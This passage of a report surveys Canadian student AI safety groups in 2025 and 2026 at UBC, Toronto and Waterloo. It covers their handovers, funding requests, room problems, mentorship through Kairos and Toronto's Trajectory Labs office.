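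A year later, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026* reported that at least 15 of that group's members had gone into AI safety roles. Its main advice was to spot promising people during the introductory course and invest heavily in them, especially through one-to-one meetings. Like UBC's seven, the 15 may include people who would have found such work without the group.

### Rooms, professors and successors

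The founders chose not to register UBC AI Safety as an official university club because they wanted to avoid the bureaucracy. They struggled all year to find rooms, which an official club could have booked more easily. They advise other organizers to do whatever it takes to secure good rooms early.

The founders had little luck with professors either. They went to a few networking events with AI research groups, tried personal contacts, and wrote to some professors who had publicly shown interest in AI safety. They blamed a lack of time and a shortage of faculty who clearly shared their concerns. The group also had no national AI institute nearby to turn to, since none of the three is in Vancouver.

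Lucy spent the second term in London on the Pivotal Fellowship, working on AI safety full-time. The other organizers took over her responsibilities and gave each program its own leader, which was good practice for the handover. The founders still found it hard to identify successors, although they had known from the start that they would be graduating. They recommend asking the most engaged members individually about taking over, early in the year, and having every organizer write down how to do their job.

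Both founders then left to work in AI safety. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* observes that the most impactful careers to come out of such groups have often been the organizers' own. Lucy and Josh similarly concluded that running a group does not reliably change other students' career plans, though it was how they got into the field themselves.

### After the handover

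The group continued after its founders left. UBC AI Safety's *Fall Launch Social*, undated but probably from autumn 2025, records 46 people at a social to open the year, nearly as many as at the original launch. On 24 September 2025, the new organizers started a technical reading group that met every two weeks. According to UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025), 15 people came to the first session, which surveyed current research, and seven came to the fifth, which covered how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for them to check.

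The policy reading group seems to have grown. UBC AI Safety's *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm* records 14 people at a session in early 2026. The session was about the sexualized images of real people, including children, that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced at users' request. This was a present-day harm, so the successors evidently did not confine the group to catastrophic risks. The speaker, Annie Wang, was a master's student who worked in a UBC laboratory and at the Vector Institute, which gave the group a personal link to one of the national institutes.

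The policy group now invites faculty as well as students. UBC AI Safety's *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms* lists 11 people at a session with a Dr. Nelson, who uses computational methods to study social movements and institutions. It is not known whether the successors have introduced the compulsory projects or repeated the career survey.

Students who want to continue after the courses may also have more options in the city. In 2025 the group's founders knew of no significant AI safety organization in Vancouver, and Josh thought this was one reason careers in the field seemed out of reach. By August 2026 the city had a Vancouver AI Safety Hub. One of the hub's founders, Krystal Pan, did her master's degree at McGill and Mila. allai.events' *VAM! Talks* (2026) lists a talk by her on the gaps she had found in the field and her attempts to fill them.

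## New groups in Toronto and Waterloo, 2025 and 2026

Toronto had an office for people working on AI safety well before Vancouver did. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Canada — Toronto Coworking Space* records a grant of 183,518 Canadian dollars in August 2023 to lease a space for about fifteen people for one year. Since 1 January 2025, a nonprofit called Trajectory Labs has run a larger office downtown, also funded by Open Philanthropy. In autumn 2025, a student founded an AI safety group at the University of Toronto. Another student started one in Waterloo in January 2026, with much less outside help.

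### Trajectory Labs and the Toronto meetup

Trajectory Labs grew out of an office and a meetup that shared a building and an organizer. The Toronto AI Safety Meetup has existed since at least June 2023, when members gathered in a pub after a public debate in the city on whether AI threatens human existence. iter.ca's *Morphing meetups and me*, by someone who began attending in 2024 and later helped out, describes meetings of about ten people in a badly ventilated WeWork room. One person would talk for an hour or two on one subject, such as an interpretability paper from Anthropic or which jobs AI would replace first, while the others asked questions.

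When the WeWork lease ran out at the start of 2025, the office and the meetup moved to a bigger and more expensive coworking space. The organizers renamed the meetup AI Safety Thursdays. Open Philanthropy contributed C$359,100 to the new office and to events led by Mario Gibney, the executive director of Trajectory Labs.

Students can apply to join the Trajectory Labs office, which is free for those it admits. In *Announcing Trajectory Labs*, Gibney and Eberschlag report over 30 members with round-the-clock access and two shared lunches a week. The members include undergraduates and graduate students, but most of the examples they name are researchers or people changing careers. Students can also attend talks without joining. Trajectory Labs holds technical talks on Thursdays and policy talks on Tuesdays, which cost most people $5 but are free for students and job seekers. It also streams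 talks online and hosts weekend hackathons.

The organizers introduced the $5 charge because too many people were coming. The iter.ca author disliked the charge, and disliked even more that the evenings had become lectures. The organizers now asked people to hold their questions until the end, and guests wanted to connect on LinkedIn. However, the published schedule includes an hour and a half of open discussion after each talk, and some evenings have no speaker. At one of these, on whether AI is a financial bubble, Gibney asked everyone to read two opposing articles for forty minutes and then discuss them in small groups, much as UBC's students did with their textbook. Still, a second-year student may find it harder to speak up in front of professionals than among classmates.

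The same author says that most people in Toronto who are serious about AI safety would rather live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and that those who stay are attached to Canada, have family in the city or can't get a visa. If that is right, a student group in Toronto could do its job well and still add few people to the local community.

### The Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative

Joseph Kostousov, a second-year economics student, founded the Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative (TAISI) at the start of the 2025–26 academic year. He had first read about AI safety in his last year of high school. In an interview with the University of Toronto's economics department, he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades and called the problem urgent and "kind of neglected".

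Kostousov is most interested in risks that arise when many AI systems interact. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the economy as AI agents come to run it, even if no single system rebels. He hopes to apply game theory to such problems, and he sees the race to build advanced AI as a matter for economists too. Each developer expects great military superiority if it builds advanced AI first, so he thinks only national and international cooperation can reduce the danger.

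Kairos gave TAISI its start-up money through the Pathfinder Fellowship and put Kostousov in touch with organizers elsewhere. At the time of the interview, TAISI was preparing an introductory fellowship with governance and alignment tracks. Students on each track would meet over dinner once a week for eight weeks and discuss three or four papers with a facilitator. Kostousov invited applicants from every discipline and wanted the course to help undergraduates work out which part of the field suited them.

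The interview is undated, but applications were due on the 23rd for a start in the week of the 25th, which fits January 2026. There is no record of whether the fellowships took place or how many students finished them. The University of Toronto's directory of student groups lists TAISI as hosting fellowships, but that entry dates from November 2025, probably before the first ones began. The entry lists two officers, Kostousov and an interim executive, and no events.

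TAISI also had a Discord server with over 100 students. Joining takes only a few seconds, so the membership shows some interest on campus but not how many people would come to dinner every week. In August 2026, organizers at Waterloo wrote that they were talking to the Toronto group about a meetup for student organizers in Ontario, which is the best evidence that the Toronto group outlasted its first year.

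By then Kostousov was also working on a second club. In *Build a flourishing EA group at the University of Toronto*, Kostousov and Wan (2026) looked for students to help expand the effective altruism group, which ran introductory fellowships but no other community events. They considered the university, which has more than 100,000 students, a great opportunity.

There is no record of an earlier student club for AI safety at the University of Toronto. The closest is illuminAI, which has held events since 2020. It describes its subject as the "ethical, societal, and safety-related dimensions" of computer science and AI, and its activities as workshops, articles and videos that often involve the arts. Another club, on trustworthy machine intelligence, has worked on projects such as removing bias from facial recognition, but neither club offers a course on alignment.

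Neither the interview nor the directory entry mentions the Vector Institute or the Schwartz Reisman Institute, so any ties TAISI has to them are also undocumented. Both institutes help run the Toronto AI Safety Reading Group, which TAISI's members could attend.

### The Waterloo AI Association

Kylie Cruz, a second-year computer science student at Wilfrid Laurier University, founded the Waterloo AI Association (WAIA) in January 2026 and launched it publicly on 11 March. Most of what is known about it comes from a funding request that Cruz posted in August on Manifund, a crowdfunding site where donors pay only if pledges reach a minimum. In the request, the Waterloo AI Association (2026) reports five events, a leadership team of eight and 22 members, who may include the leaders.

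The *About WAIA* page on the Waterloo AI Association's website credits both Cruz and King Dixon with founding the group and traces it to "a conversation between friends". According to the request, however, Cruz founded it alone and recruited Dixon as co-founder within two weeks of the launch.

It is also unclear what the five events were. Waterloo AI Association's *Events* advertised five, without dates: an introductory meeting, a discussion of AI safety, a session for taking LinkedIn portraits, a game night on writing prompts, and an evening of telling human answers from a machine's. If these five took place, most were more social or career-oriented than a typical AI safety group's program. That may have been a sensible way to attract people who had never heard of AI safety.

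Cruz wanted $2,000 to $5,000, mainly to run an introductory fellowship modelled on BlueDot's courses. Students would do one reading a week for eight weeks and discuss each one for ninety minutes. The full $5,000 would pay for two groups of 12 to 20 students, four to six public events, publicity, and travel to meet other organizers, while $2,000 would pay for one group. The food budget was $60 a session, or $3 to $5 a head, which would buy snacks but not dinners like those at UBC.

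In the request, Cruz feared that a first course might attract 20 applicants, admit 15 and end with only six. The application form therefore asks about midterms and co-op terms, the paid work placements that students in Waterloo alternate with their studies. Cruz also acknowledged that the group depends too much on its founder, and set a goal of having leaders by April 2027 who could run it without her.

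Cruz argues that Waterloo matters because its students take jobs at AI companies, often before they graduate, and that "there is no organized AI safety presence" to reach them first. This seems roughly right for student groups, since the earlier Waterloo AI Safety Team was apparently inactive. But the Ethics of AI Society had planned a symposium at Laurier for March 2026, the month WAIA launched, and professional research on AI safety was also under way. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced US$412,500 over two years for a team led by Poupart, a computer scientist at Waterloo, and Ganapathi, of Carleton University in Ottawa. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Kairos, was therefore already paying for AI safety research in Waterloo when Cruz started the group.

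WAIA had no outside funding. Cruz had spent about $260 of her own money and sought support from two other organizations before turning to Manifund. Kairos rejected the group's Pathfinder application in August 2026, and Laurier's students' union refused to register the club, which had applied on 15 July. Cruz gives no reason for the union's decision in her Manifund request. By the end of August nobody had pledged anything on Manifund, and there is no later record of the outcome.

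### Mentors, money and rooms

According to Cruz, Kairos turned WAIA down because Kairos had too few mentors, not because of any weakness in the group. A shortage is plausible, since the program had grown quickly and few people have the experience it requires. Kairos asks mentors in its *Pathfinder Fellowship* to have run a university group, typically for at least a year, and to hold three weekly one-hour calls with each new organizer, then meet every month or two. Even so, with more applicants than mentors, Kairos would have had to choose among them, and its criteria may have counted against a group that had never run a course.

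A mentor mostly saves a new organizer from working everything out alone. An organizer at Durham University, quoted on Kairos's website, valued getting comments on ideas over several weeks, from planning through publicity to evaluation. Another, at a Brazilian university, believed that their group would not exist without the program. Kairos chose these testimonials, however, and WAIA started without the program. Cruz also had an adviser, Tzu Kit Chan of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, whose conversations with her shaped the group's plans for April to August. The rejection therefore deprived WAIA more of money than of advice. Beginners can get Kairos's funding only together with a mentor, so a shortage of mentors shuts them out of both.

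TAISI's grant could pay for the weekly dinners, and Kairos will fund expenses ranging from pizza to computing time. WAIA ran five events on almost no budget. A small reading group would have cost little more, but two courses for up to 40 people need rooms and food.

Registration would have solved the first of those problems. Laurier's union lets recognized clubs book rooms for free and apply for event funding, whereas WAIA has to rent rooms. UBC's unregistered group also had trouble getting rooms. University of Toronto's *Getting involved* says the computer science department offers affiliated clubs room bookings and funding, and also introductions to faculty, but it is not known whether TAISI has applied for affiliation. Cruz still planned to reapply to Laurier's union, though she saw one advantage in the refusal, because an independent group can admit students from Waterloo and Conestoga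 College without Laurier's permission.

Registering as an official university club would not have changed how the group received a Kairos grant, because Kairos tells applicants that such clubs do not count as legal entities.

TAISI had Kairos's support and a listing in its university's directory, while WAIA had neither. But TAISI also started earlier, at a far larger university, in a city with weekly AI safety talks. It is not certain that TAISI achieved more. WAIA's first months are better documented than anything TAISI did with its grant, because Cruz had to show donors what WAIA had done.

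Other student groups may have started in Canada in these years without leaving a public page. Students without a campus group can join a national online meetup. BlueDot Impact's *Canada AI Safety* invited people to the second one in November 2025, with support from AI Governance and Safety Canada and Trajectory Labs. Cinthia Nemoto's *Canada AI Safety*, an invitation to a July meetup, describes the meetups as monthly and open to anyone curious.
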